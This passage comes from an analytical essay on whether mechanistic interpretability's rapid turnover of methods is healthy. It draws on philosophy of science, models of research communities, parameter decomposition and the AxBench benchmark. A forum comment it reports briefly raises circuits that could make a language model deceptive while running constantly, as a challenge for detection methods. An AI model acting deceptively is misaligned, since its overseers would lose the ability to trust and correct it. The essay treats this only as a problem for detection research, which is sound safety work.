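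Calling interpretability pre-paradigmatic gives a reasonable basis for expecting turnover, but it does little to separate healthy exploration from missing foundations, because a pre-paradigmatic field by definition has no agreed foundations. The prefix "pre" suggests that foundations will come, but Kuhn did not promise this. He called the road to consensus extraordinarily arduous and left it open whether some parts of social science had ever reached consensus.

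The argument is also hard to refute, because its defenders can take continued turnover as a sign that the field is still early and stable methods as a sign that it has matured. To make the argument testable, they have to say what should be different in five years. One candidate comes from Kuhn's description of normal science, which implies that papers in a maturing field should increasingly take earlier results as given instead of arguing for them again.

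Interpretability does only moderately well by this standard. Four years after Olah and colleagues proposed building on features and circuits, Olah and Jermyn still treated features as open to debate. But researchers now widely expect one another to test an interpretation by intervening on the network, and they rarely argue about whether networks contain any understandable structure.

There is no clear historical limit on how long a field can go without a paradigm. Optics had none from antiquity until Newton, while electrical research needed only some decades of concentrated work to find one. But interpretability researchers can read every weight exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, so they should learn much more in a decade than early electrical researchers did. Counting years may be less useful than counting the serious, well-funded attempts at a foundation that the field has failed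 to agree on. There have been perhaps two since 2020, one based on neurons and one on learned dictionaries. That is too few to condemn the field, but its youth should become a weaker excuse with each further failed attempt.

### Sharkey's case that the field already has a paradigm

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025), Lee Sharkey, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that interpretability already has a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older tradition of modelling the mind with artificial neural networks. That tradition supplied the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that representations can overlap as sums of directions.

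The methods have precedents too. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most excite a neuron, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with neurons in the visual system in 1959. They switch off parts of a network, as neuroscientists do with parts of the brain by burning or cooling tissue. Even the standards for a good result are similar. Interpretability researchers found a "Donald Trump" neuron in 2021, much as neuroscientists had found a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005.

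Within this paradigm Sharkey distinguishes two "waves". The first ran from about 2012 to 2021, when many people doubted that deep networks had any understandable structure, so finding some was an achievement. Polysemantic neurons caused its crisis, although neuroscientists had known of similar cells for years under the name "mixed selectivity". The second wave began in 2022 with superposition and sparse dictionaries. Sharkey dates its crisis to 2025 and describes Google DeepMind's disappointing SAE results, published that March, as the final trigger.

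By then, Sharkey argues, the second wave had accumulated a list of anomalies. Researchers had no satisfactory definition of a feature. They could not say where a multidimensional feature begins and ends, or why features form particular shapes. elsiejang1's *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* gives the example of the days of the week, whose directions lie in a circle, which superposition doesn't predict. Larger dictionaries split features into narrower ones. Researchers had also proposed separate repairs for representations that span several layers or attention heads, but these repairs did not fit together.

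The case for inheritance is persuasive for ideas but less so for methods. One commenter with a neuroscience background noted that nearly every science learns about a system by turning parts of it up or down. The commenter added that many of the shared ideas date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped so much that it is hard to say which field an idea belonged to. Another commenter objected that the account omits the large literature on explainable machine learning, which had already discussed many of the same problems. Sharkey concedes that the choice of ancestor is subjective, and that interpretability could fairly count as pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning.

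Talk of crisis also calls for some caution, because researchers in some fields declare a crisis more readily than those in others. Potts, the Stanford critic of the SAE boom, thinks interpretability researchers do more hand-wringing than anyone else in AI. When reports appeared that some supposed breakthroughs in post-training (the later stages of training a language model) came from contaminated data, researchers in that area carried on and made progress.

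If Sharkey is right, interpretability's youth doesn't explain its troubles, because its foundations are decades old. Sharkey admits that these foundations have not brought computational neuroscience very far. Rapid turnover would then be a sign of poor foundations rather than missing ones, which is not much better.

### A good paradigm and a relevant one

The LessWrong user TsviBT replied under Sharkey's post that people mostly say "pre-paradigmatic" when they mean that a field has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts of it that matter most. TsviBT called this "pre-good-relevant-paradigm" and wanted a single word for it, because fields in this condition share features that affect how people should organise research in them.

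Kuhn later moved close to this position in a 1969 postscript, where he granted that the rival schools of an early field have paradigms of their own. As the field matures, it gains a different kind of paradigm, one that makes normal puzzle-solving possible. On that reading, Sharkey and TsviBT can both be right, and the useful question is how good the available paradigms are.

Another commenter thought it was enough to say that the field lacks good paradigms, and pointed to an earlier post from 2024 that scores candidate paradigms. The post rates each one out of five for evidence, generality and open-endedness, meaning how easily later work can build on it. The mathematical framework for transformers gets 4.5, 5 and 5, and superposition gets 3, 4 and 5. The hypothesis that features are directions gets only 2 for both generality and open-endedness, because "feature" has no independent definition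 and a failure to find a direction can always have a mundane cause, such as a bad dataset.

The post compares even the top-scoring mathematical framework to a complete account of an organism's chemistry, which would be correct but would not show whether the organism has goals.

Superposition's score of 3 for evidence reflects doubts about whether the success of SAEs supports it. Suppose animals vary in leg length and tail length, and only three species exist. An SAE might well learn one feature for each species. All three features would be easy to interpret, but the SAE would have missed the two variables that generate the data, and its success would be weak evidence for superposition.

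These scores are one person's judgement, and they leave out whether a community adopts the idea, which is central to Kuhn. But the weak point they show is real. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation for the tangled neurons of InceptionV1.

### Parameter decomposition

Sharkey's candidate for a third wave is parameter decomposition, which breaks up a network's weights instead of its activations. The basic unit is a mechanism, a part of the weights that does one job. If one mechanism stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should make no difference to text that doesn't depend on that fact. This approach also gives features a definition they had lacked, since a feature is now whatever property of the input triggers a particular mechanism.

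Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced an expensive and temperamental first version of the method. The current version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes from Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts and a small remainder Δ:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

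Each part reads one direction, v, in the incoming activations and writes to one direction, u, in the output. For every token, a second network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies each part by a number m between g and 1 and checks whether the model still makes the same predictions. A part with g = 1 must stay at full strength, while a part with g = 0 can be weakened by any amount or removed. Training favours parts that are rarely important, so that a few of them account for each prediction.

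Whether a part looks irrelevant can depend on which other parts are removed with it. Suppose the correct output is 2, and a decomposition has three parts contributing 2, 5 and −5. Removing the last two together leaves the output at 2, so both look irrelevant. But removing only one of them gives −3 or 7. If the method instead multiplies each of the two by its own random number between 0 and 1, the average squared error is about 4.2, while the worst choice gives 25. With thousands of parts, random choices will rarely hit the worst combinations, so VPD searches for them.

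Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It produced about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. A model rebuilt from all the parts, without the remainder, predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. Using only the parts that had any importance reduced this to about 12%. That is a large loss, although a single SAE replacing one layer of GPT-4 scored about 10% on the same measure.

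Braun and colleagues studied how a model predicts "her" in the sentence "The princess lost her crown", where it gives the word a probability of 0.586. When they searched for a small set of parts that could produce this word, without testing the worst combinations of the other parts, they found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. But when they added the other parts back in the most damaging combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that did test such combinations kept 150 parts, which still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 when the other parts were added back in a damaging combination. Braun and colleagues suspect that much earlier work on finding circuits has the same fault, which would mean that many of the small circuits it found are incomplete.

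VPD has clear weaknesses of its own. The decomposition withstands a search for a damaging combination that runs for about 20 steps but fails completely at 160, and Braun and colleagues don't know how much resistance is enough. They also edited one part by hand to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples worked better. They had picked the task because it looked easy.

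The May 2026 forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls its approach, VPD, "more-or-less ready" to apply to models that people care about. A commenter wondered whether VPD relies too much on parts being rarely active, since the circuits that make a model deceptive might run almost all the time. A reply said that VPD can find parts that are active on nearly every token, but would have trouble separating several such circuits in the same layer.

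Sharkey wrote in 2025 that parameter decomposition was not yet a third wave, and that is still a fair description. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists learned features, directions in activations, and written descriptions as the basis of most current tools, but not decomposed weights. Shone, Dunlap, and Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, favour a return to individual neurons. The second wave therefore has at least two proposed successors, each with a different basic unit.

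### Exploring without fixed metrics

Olah and Jermyn think a field in this state should rely heavily on qualitative work. They illustrate the danger of summary statistics with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with nearly the same averages, spread and correlation. Graphing the datasets reveals differences that these statistics don't show: one is a scatter of points around a line, one is a smooth curve, and in each of the other two a single outlier determines the correlation or slope.

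Looking at examples can also mislead, so Olah and Jermyn propose a test they call the signal of structure. An observation passes if its pattern is too detailed to be noise and could only have come from the thing under study. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells pass because no flaw in a lens would produce such regular compartments. The weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1 also pass. Such an observation can count as evidence even if the researcher picked it out of hundreds of unremarkable ones.

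When applying this test, it is usually easy to rule out noise but hard to rule out other sources of structure. Olah and Jermyn point out that some saliency maps look detailed only because they copy the outlines of the original image. Any method that describes a network's response to text has the same problem, because text is full of structure that has nothing to do with the network. Curve-detector weights are much less prone to this problem because researchers can read them without giving the network any input.

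Potts is sympathetic to this defence but wary of it, partly because of a first career in linguistics. Noam Chomsky published *The Minimalist Program* in 1995 and has always presented it as a programme, not a theory. More than 30 years later, linguists joke that it still hasn't become one. Potts mainly objects that working without benchmarks makes it harder for new ideas to be noticed. An outsider with a strange idea can attract attention by doing well on a benchmark. Without one, popular groups get attention whatever they do, and everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions.

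Potts agrees that benchmarks can tempt people to refine old ideas, but thinks the field can have both freedom and fair comparisons. Potts's group built the AxBench benchmark in a few months for very little money, and Anthropic could afford a new one every week. If benchmarks are that cheap, nobody needs to let any one of them define success.

This answers Olah and Jermyn's worry about getting stuck on a bad metric better than it answers their worry about measuring the wrong thing. AxBench tests how well a method steers a model, and prompting does very well at that without explaining anything. But without such contests during the SAE boom, the field judged methods mostly by reputation rather than by careful qualitative work, according to both Potts and a defender of SAEs. It is probably better to keep the qualitative work and hold many contests that are easy to run alongside it.

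### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought Kuhn had made scientific change look like mob psychology, offered a way to judge a line of research while it is still going on. In a 1970 essay, he described a research programme as a hard core of ideas that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when a result contradicts their predictions. The programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away known results.

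Astronomy provides an example of each. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where to look, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody found.

The hard core of the SAE programme is the claim that a network's activations are sums of a few feature directions. The choice of penalty, activation function and dictionary size belongs to the protective belt. The programme was progressive in 2023 because it made a successful prediction. If the superposition hypothesis was true, the right directions should be easier to understand than neurons, and they were by a wide margin in Bricken and colleagues' blind ratings.

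Later adjustments have a weaker record. To correct the shrinkage that the sparsity penalty causes, researchers designed activation functions that decide separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is. This was a sensible repair to a measuring instrument, but it predicted nothing new about networks. The incompatible repairs for features that span several layers look more like degeneration. Researchers also made the risky prediction that the programme's features would help with practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests, and the results were mixed at best. However, the swap of "Texas" for "California" was a successful new prediction from a closely related method. By 2025 the programme was still producing some good predictions about particular computations, but researchers were mostly defending its claim to have found the basic units.

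Parameter decomposition has at least one success of the kind Lakatos wanted. In June 2025 Sharkey predicted that it could probably avoid feature splitting. When Braun and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times its usual number of parts, the number it used hardly changed. This success is less impressive because Sharkey and colleagues designed the method largely to solve such problems, and because the explanation for it has changed. Sharkey had expected the benefit to come from making the parts add up to the original weights, but Braun and colleagues attribute it mainly to the requirement that irrelevant parts be removable in any combination.

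Lakatos's standard, like Kuhn's account of the early stage, sets no time limit. A degenerating programme can recover, so Lakatos would not say when scientists should abandon one, and Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no deadline forbids nothing. Lakatos answered that people may stick with a struggling programme as long as they keep an honest public record of its failures, but that journals and funders are free to turn them away. Under that rule, interpretability researchers could continue with almost any method, but the field's youth would not justify funding every method.

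### An induction from disappointing methods

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott think the record is already bad enough to act on. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that interpretability findings have regularly caused excitement for more than a decade and that none has stood the test of time. Their examples are:

- feature visualisations, whose neurons often turned out to be polysemantic
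- saliency maps, some of which barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values
- a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset
- a months-long study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, whose explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly
- SAEs

They conclude that funders should scale the work down and assume for planning purposes that it will not succeed.

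They also doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of a large model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph without losing the rare cases that matter most for safety. This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against explanations of single behaviours, which most circuit research attempts. VPD's 150 parts for one pronoun suggest that even these explanations may be long.

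The argument from the record resembles the pessimistic induction in philosophy, which people usually trace to Larry Laudan's 1981 paper *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. Laudan listed theories that worked well in their day but described things that don't exist, such as crystalline spheres in the heavens, phlogiston, caloric (a supposed fluid of heat) and the ether. He used them to argue that a theory's success is poor evidence that it is true. Others went further and concluded that today's successful theories are probably false too.

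Hendrycks and Hiscott's list differs in kind from Laudan's because they think their examples were never very successful. Their argument is closer to an ordinary one from a track record, and this affects which of the usual replies are useful. Philosophers who believe that science approaches the truth often say that Laudan's induction should cover only mature theories that made striking new predictions. Interpretability is hardly mature, but if it does mature, the failures of its early methods may be a poor guide to its later ones.

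Another reply is that important parts of a theory often survive its replacement. John Worrall pointed out in 1989 that Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected light carried over into James Clerk Maxwell's theory, even though Fresnel was wrong about what light is. A few results in interpretability have survived in a similar way, such as the account of the curve detectors.

Marc Lange's 2002 reply is the most relevant here because it concerns turnover itself. Suppose a field holds ten beliefs. Nine are true and never change, but it replaces the tenth twenty times because it keeps getting it wrong. Of the 30 beliefs the field has held, at least 20 were false, yet at any given moment nine out of ten were true. Counting discarded ideas therefore exaggerates how much of a field is wrong if all the changes are to one belief. In interpretability, many of the changes have been to the choice of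 basic unit. Lange's argument helps the field only if it also has many true beliefs that don't change, and its list of settled findings is short.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also selected five disappointments and no successes, and the five differ in kind. The BERT result is a single cautionary finding, and the Chinchilla study is a single application. Written descriptions of activations have since had at least one practical benefit, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to find faulty training data. The essay instead recommends representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks helped develop that method, and it is also recent and exciting, so a strict version of the induction would count against it too.

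The track record justifies low expectations for any new method supported by the same sort of evidence as the old ones. Saliency maps, the BERT neuron and the Chinchilla explanation all showed problems when someone changed the network, the dataset or the task format. A method whose inventors have already tried all three changes is not typical of Hendrycks and Hiscott's sample, so their induction applies much less to it.

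## When competition between methods selects the better one

A field can tolerate many failed methods if researchers reliably notice which ones work and switch to those. The most optimistic account of turnover in interpretability is that each leading method replaced the last because it worked better. Philosophers and social scientists have used simple mathematical models of research communities to show when we can expect competition to select better methods.

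### Choosing between two methods

Suppose two interpretability methods compete at finding hidden flaws in AI models. The established method succeeds 55% of the time and the new one 50%. Nobody knows these figures, so researchers try each method on n models and adopt whichever succeeds more often. The gap between the observed success rates will average 0.05, with a standard deviation of

√[(0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / n]

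With 20 trials of each method, the standard deviation of the observed gap is 0.158, about three times the true gap. Under the normal approximation, the worse method will look better about 38% of the time. Reducing that risk to 5% takes about 540 trials of each method.

Suppose the score is also biased. The new method produces fluent explanations, and a judge who likes them counts some of its failures as successes, which raises its measured success rate from 0.50 to 0.60. The table gives the chance that the worse method scores higher.

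| Trials of each method | Fair score | Score that adds 0.10 to the worse method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 63% |
| 100 | 24% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99% |

Competition needs a valid measure and enough trials to select the better method. More trials reduce the effect of luck, but if the score favors the worse method, they make the wrong choice almost certain. For example, the reconstruction score for natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can mislead, since an NLA that started from false summaries scored nearly as well as a normal one. The trials also have to be independent. If the question is whether a method will work on the next model, a thousand prompts to one model are closer to a single trial.

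### Dividing researchers between methods

Even a perfect score can't help select a method that nobody is working on. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked how a community should divide its effort when everyone agrees which method is more promising. He imagined chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building physical models. If each chemist picks the method with the better odds, they all choose crystallography, and they all fail if it can't solve this molecule.

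Kitcher described each method by a return function, which is the probability that it succeeds if n people work on it. One version is

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

Here pᵢ is method i's chance of success given unlimited effort, and k is how quickly extra people help. If at most one of the methods can succeed, a community of N people does best by assigning this many to the first:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

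With 40 people, p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.1, the community has a 49% chance of success if everyone works on the better method. The chance rises to 70% if 23 people work on that method and 17 work on the other.

Selfish motives can produce nearly the same split. Suppose solving the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. With all 40 people on the first method, each has about a 1.2% chance of the prize, while the first person to switch would have a 2.9% chance. People keep switching until 27 are on the first method and 13 on the second, which gives the community a 68% chance of solving the problem. On this account, an interpretability researcher who takes up a neglected method just to get noticed may be helping the field.

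This mechanism can fail when a method needs a critical mass of people, a case Kitcher modelled with an S-shaped return function. Consider the same 40 people and the same prospects, but with a method needing 15 people to reach its full chance of success. If everyone is on the first method, anyone who switches alone lowers their chance of the prize from 1.25% to about 0.4%, so nobody leaves. Four people who switch together would each have a chance of about 1.3%. Kitcher concluded that it can help if laboratory heads can move their whole group at once. Company teams in interpretability can do this, which matters for methods that need expensive training runs or shared software.

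Kitcher also assumed that everyone can recognise a correct answer when someone finds it, and interpretability meets this assumption least well. The chemists will know when they have the molecule's structure. If they didn't, the prize would go to whoever proposed the most convincing structure, and ambitious researchers would divide themselves among the methods that produce the most convincing answers.

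### Sharing results too quickly

In Kitcher's model, researchers already know each method's prospects, but real researchers have to learn them from results. Zollman found in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that a group can learn less reliably when its members share results more widely.

In a hypothetical example, four doctors know an old treatment well and are unsure about a new one, which is in fact better. They put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they favour, so only the last two try the new one. Both get unlucky results, which had a 16% chance of happening. Each result is 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better. After the doctors share their results, even the one most confident in the new treatment puts the probability at 0.46, so all four use the old treatment. They never discover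 the mistake, because they learn nothing about the new treatment by using the old one. If the most confident doctor had seen only their own result, they would have put the probability at 0.56 and tried the new treatment again.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. The simulated researchers started with random opinions and updated them using their own results and those of the people they were connected to. Groups in which each person was connected to only two others settled on the better option more often than groups in which everyone saw everyone's results, but the fully connected groups were much faster. Among all possible networks of six people, four of the five most reliable had so few connections that removing any one connection would have split the group.

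*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with other values and found that this effect depends heavily on them. Zollman had used success rates of 50% and 50.1%, which are very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of limited sharing was under two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and zero from 52.5% upward. Larger groups also gained little from limited sharing. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups chose correctly 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Groups in which each researcher had two neighbours were always right but took 1,977 rounds.

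Limited sharing therefore helps only when the problem is hard because the options are almost equally good, the samples are small, or few people are working on it. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be strange to withhold data in these circumstances. They prefer other remedies, such as agreed standards for how much evidence is enough, or researchers who are stubborn or curious enough to keep trying an option that looks worse.

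Some of this fits interpretability. Researchers post results quickly, and many questions have few independent trials. The retreat from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2025, when one respected team's disappointing results changed many minds, looks a bit like the four doctors' mistake. But the doctors' mistake was permanent because everyone stopped using the new treatment. In interpretability, some people kept using SAEs and others have gone back to probes and single neurons, so dropping a method is less final than in the model.

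### Whether the field should have spread its bets

Potts, the Stanford critic of the SAE boom, thinks that a rational community would have kept working on a variety of methods. Potts is appealing to a standard popular among SAE researchers themselves, many of whom share their work on LessWrong, a forum devoted to rational thinking. The mathematical case for SAEs had known gaps. An SAE loses some of the information in the activations, and the features it finds aren't the only ones that would fit. By the standard of rationality, an airtight case might have justified concentrating on SAEs before there was much experimental evidence, but with weak theory and little evidence, Potts argues, people should have divided their effort.

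Continuing to develop alternatives would also have required few resources. Potts estimates that training thousands or even millions of tiny supervised models, such as probes, can take fewer resources than training one large SAE.

Kitcher's formula supports a stronger version of this argument, in which a portfolio makes sense even if SAEs were the most promising method. Under the first return function, a community should put everyone on one method only if p₁/p₂ is at least e^(kN). In the 40-person example, the better method would have to be about 55 times as promising as its rival. With ten people, 2.7 times would be enough. A small field can therefore be right to concentrate on one method, as can a field whose methods need a critical mass of researchers. Interpretability has no good estimates of these quantities, so the formula supports Potts's general point but can't be used to calculate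 how many people should have worked on something else.

Potts also calls the convergence on SAEs irrational. That is less certain, because sensible individuals can produce a herd. Zollman (2025) explains this in *Beliefs and Social Networks* with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose you are fourth, you draw two blue and one red, and the first three people have all said red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds. Together, your two draws contain either three of each colour or four reds and two blues, so red is already the better guess. The second announcement makes red only slightly more likely, and the third adds very little, because that person would have said red whatever they drew. You therefore say red, and so does everyone after you. Their agreement may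 rest on little more than the first person's draw, even though it looks like overwhelming evidence.

Someone choosing a research topic in 2024 was in a similar position. They could see that several respected groups had chosen SAEs, but not how much independent evidence each group had. Joining them may have been reasonable for that person but bad for the field. Zollman makes the related point that exploration is a public good, because one person bears the burden of trying an unpromising option and everyone benefits from the result. Individuals will therefore tend to explore too little. It makes more sense to ask funders and large laboratories to support a range of methods than to expect this of a graduate student who needs a job.

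### Rewards that spread poor methods

The researchers in the models so far have wanted to find the better method, or at least to win a prize for finding it. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) studied what happens when careers depend on publishing. They argue that research practices can evolve much as living things do, because practices vary between laboratories, some lead to more publications and so to better jobs, and students learn them from their supervisors. If careless work produces publishable results faster, it will spread even when nobody cheats or deliberately lowers their standards.

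An example simpler than their model shows how fast this can happen. Suppose careful laboratories publish one paper a year, and 10% of their findings are false. Quick laboratories publish two, and 40% of their findings are false. No laboratory changes its own methods, but in each generation new laboratories copy existing ones in proportion to how much they publish. If 10% of laboratories start out quick, 78% will be quick after five generations, and the share of false findings in the literature will have risen from 15% to 36%.

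In Smaldino and McElreath's full simulation, laboratories investigated both new hypotheses and published ones. Selection for high output led to worse methods and more false discoveries. Replication slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

They also looked for the effect in real research, using statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Methodologists have complained about low power since at least 1962. Yet across 44 reviews of the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011, the average power to detect a small effect was only 0.24, and it didn't improve over time. This is good evidence that advice alone doesn't fix poor methods, but weaker evidence for the evolutionary explanation, because the expense of large studies could also have kept power low.

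Different rewards might change the outcome. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* extends this line of work to reforms in how scientists share research and how funders choose what to support.

### Whether interpretability rewards the wrong things

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) describes incentives that could have a similar effect. Reviewers can accept an interpretability paper because its method is new, without asking what anyone can do with it, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". The rest of machine learning has this problem too, but there a new method usually has to improve on an established benchmark. Interpretability "lacks clear signals of success", and researchers often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods, which the paper calls grading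 on a curve. A method could outperform all the others in these comparisons and still be less useful than prompting the model.

This is informed opinion from people who work in the field, not a measurement of its incentives. The paper reports that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. But that figure is about practical relevance, not rewards for novelty, and the workshop's reviewers had been primed to look for the problem.

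Interpretability meets some of Smaldino and McElreath's conditions better than others. Its practices clearly vary and pass from mentors to students, as may have happened with SAEs. It is less clear that careless work brings success. Many of the most influential researchers work for companies, where a long publication list probably matters less than in a university. The DeepMind team's negative report on SAEs was also among the field's most influential posts, which suggests that the field doesn't reward only positive findings.

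The two kinds of bad incentive would also have different effects. Rewards for novelty would make methods change quickly, whereas the process that Smaldino and McElreath describe would keep standards of evidence low for decades. A field could suffer from both, with a new method every two years and the same weak tests each time. The best sign of trouble would therefore be standards that don't improve as methods change. Interpretability looks somewhat better on this measure than psychology did, because researchers now routinely test their interpretations by intervening on the network, and benchmarks have begun to include simple baselines.

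Orgad and colleagues want the field to judge its work partly by whether it helps people make better decisions about AI models. They would compare methods with prompting and with fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), and check that findings carry over to other models. This would make it harder for a fluent but false explanation to succeed, but it could also bias the field towards methods that control a model without explaining it. They cite the interpretability researcher David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven work because nobody knows yet which techniques will prove useful. They accept that some research should be purely exploratory, which is probably the right compromise because the field needs both a better way to judge methods and a variety of approaches.

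### Conditions for healthy turnover

In these models, turnover is healthy when researchers switch to a method because it scores better on a measure that tracks what they care about, and when there have been enough independent trials to make luck an unlikely explanation for the better score. Some researchers also have to keep working on the alternatives long enough to reveal a mistake, and careers have to depend at least partly on being right. A valid measure matters most, because without one, larger samples and stronger competition only lead researchers to the wrong method sooner.

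Maintaining alternative methods is useful only for a while. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that the mechanisms that maintain variety can also delay agreement on a theory that works. Some methods should therefore be dropped, since a field that never drops any is no healthier than one that drops them all.

The models show what could happen in a research community, but they do not measure what has happened in interpretability. Rosenstock and colleagues say the match between such models and real communities is "loose at best", and that nobody can say with confidence which settings describe a given field. Laboratory experiments offer some support, since groups working on a hard problem sometimes find better solutions when members see less of one another's work. But Zollman's 2025 review notes that many of the models' large-scale predictions remain untested.

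Historical examples are also hard to establish. Philosophers often use peptic ulcers, which bacteria usually cause, to illustrate the danger of sharing results too widely. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and the usual account is that this led doctors to abandon the bacterial explanation for decades. More recent historical research suggests they had abandoned it before the study appeared.

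## Tests that compare old and new methods on the same task

Zach Furman thinks interpretability lacks a filter like the public benchmarks ImageNet, which tests image classification, and SWE-bench, which tests fixing real software. A commenter suggested testing interpretability methods on networks whose workings researchers already know. Furman liked the idea but saw a dilemma. Researchers can't be sure that a normally trained network learned the algorithm they expected, but a network forced to learn a particular algorithm may not resemble a normal one. He thought such tests were well worth building but couldn't replace careful experiments.

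Since early 2025, researchers have built several benchmarks as partial substitutes. They measure how well a method does a particular job, such as changing a model's behaviour or detecting a topic in its activations, and they score old and new methods the same way.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with several simpler methods at detecting a concept in a text and at steering a model to bring the concept into its answers. The tests used activations from two layers in each of two chat models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection. The 500 concepts for each layer were Gemma Scope's automatic descriptions of the SAEs' own features, so every concept had an SAE feature with a matching label.

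The simpler methods learned each concept from 144 examples, half of them containing it. A language model wrote these examples at a cost of less than a cent per concept. The simplest method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The resulting direction can be used both to detect the concept and to steer the model. Wu and colleagues also tested their own method, ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks at once.

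The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. Some passages without the concept were deliberately difficult because they used a related word in a different sense.

For steering, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept while the method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. If these ratings are a, b and c, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

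3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

The score is zero if any rating is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give examples from their own use of the test in *Steering LLMs?*. A model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" as "Bonsoir", then told the user to drink responsibly. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. A model steered towards China answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing, and scored zero.

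The table gives the averages Wu and colleagues reported. The last column shows how often each method steered better than the SAE on the same concept, counting each tie as half a win.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) | Wins against the SAE at steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
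| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested | – |

SAEs did badly at both detection and steering, but the two failures look different. When the researchers chose features using the training examples instead of the labels, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, while steering did not improve. The dictionary often did contain a good detector, but the wrong feature had the matching label.

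The detection scores also deserve some suspicion, because a classifier that only counts words and never looks inside the model scored 0.914. A method could therefore do very well on this test without having found anything interesting about the network. That is harder to do on the steering test, where the method has to change what the model does. The steering ranking is also quite different, with the probe falling from among the best methods at detection to among the worst at steering.

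Prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow prompts. But difference in means also beat the SAE on most concepts, without that advantage. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain some of the SAEs' weakness. These automatic labels tend to name particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

### What the reply to AxBench changed

Jørgensen and Hansen set out to show that SAEs could do much better with better labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they predicted a tag whenever the fraction of a post's tokens on which the feature was active passed a threshold, then found the features whose predictions best matched each tag. After discarding tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed unlikely to steer well, they kept the 50 best matches.

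They also changed several other things. They held a feature at a fixed value, whereas Wu and colleagues had added its direction to the activations. They used SAEs with fewer active features, took activations from different layers, and tested 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions for each feature.

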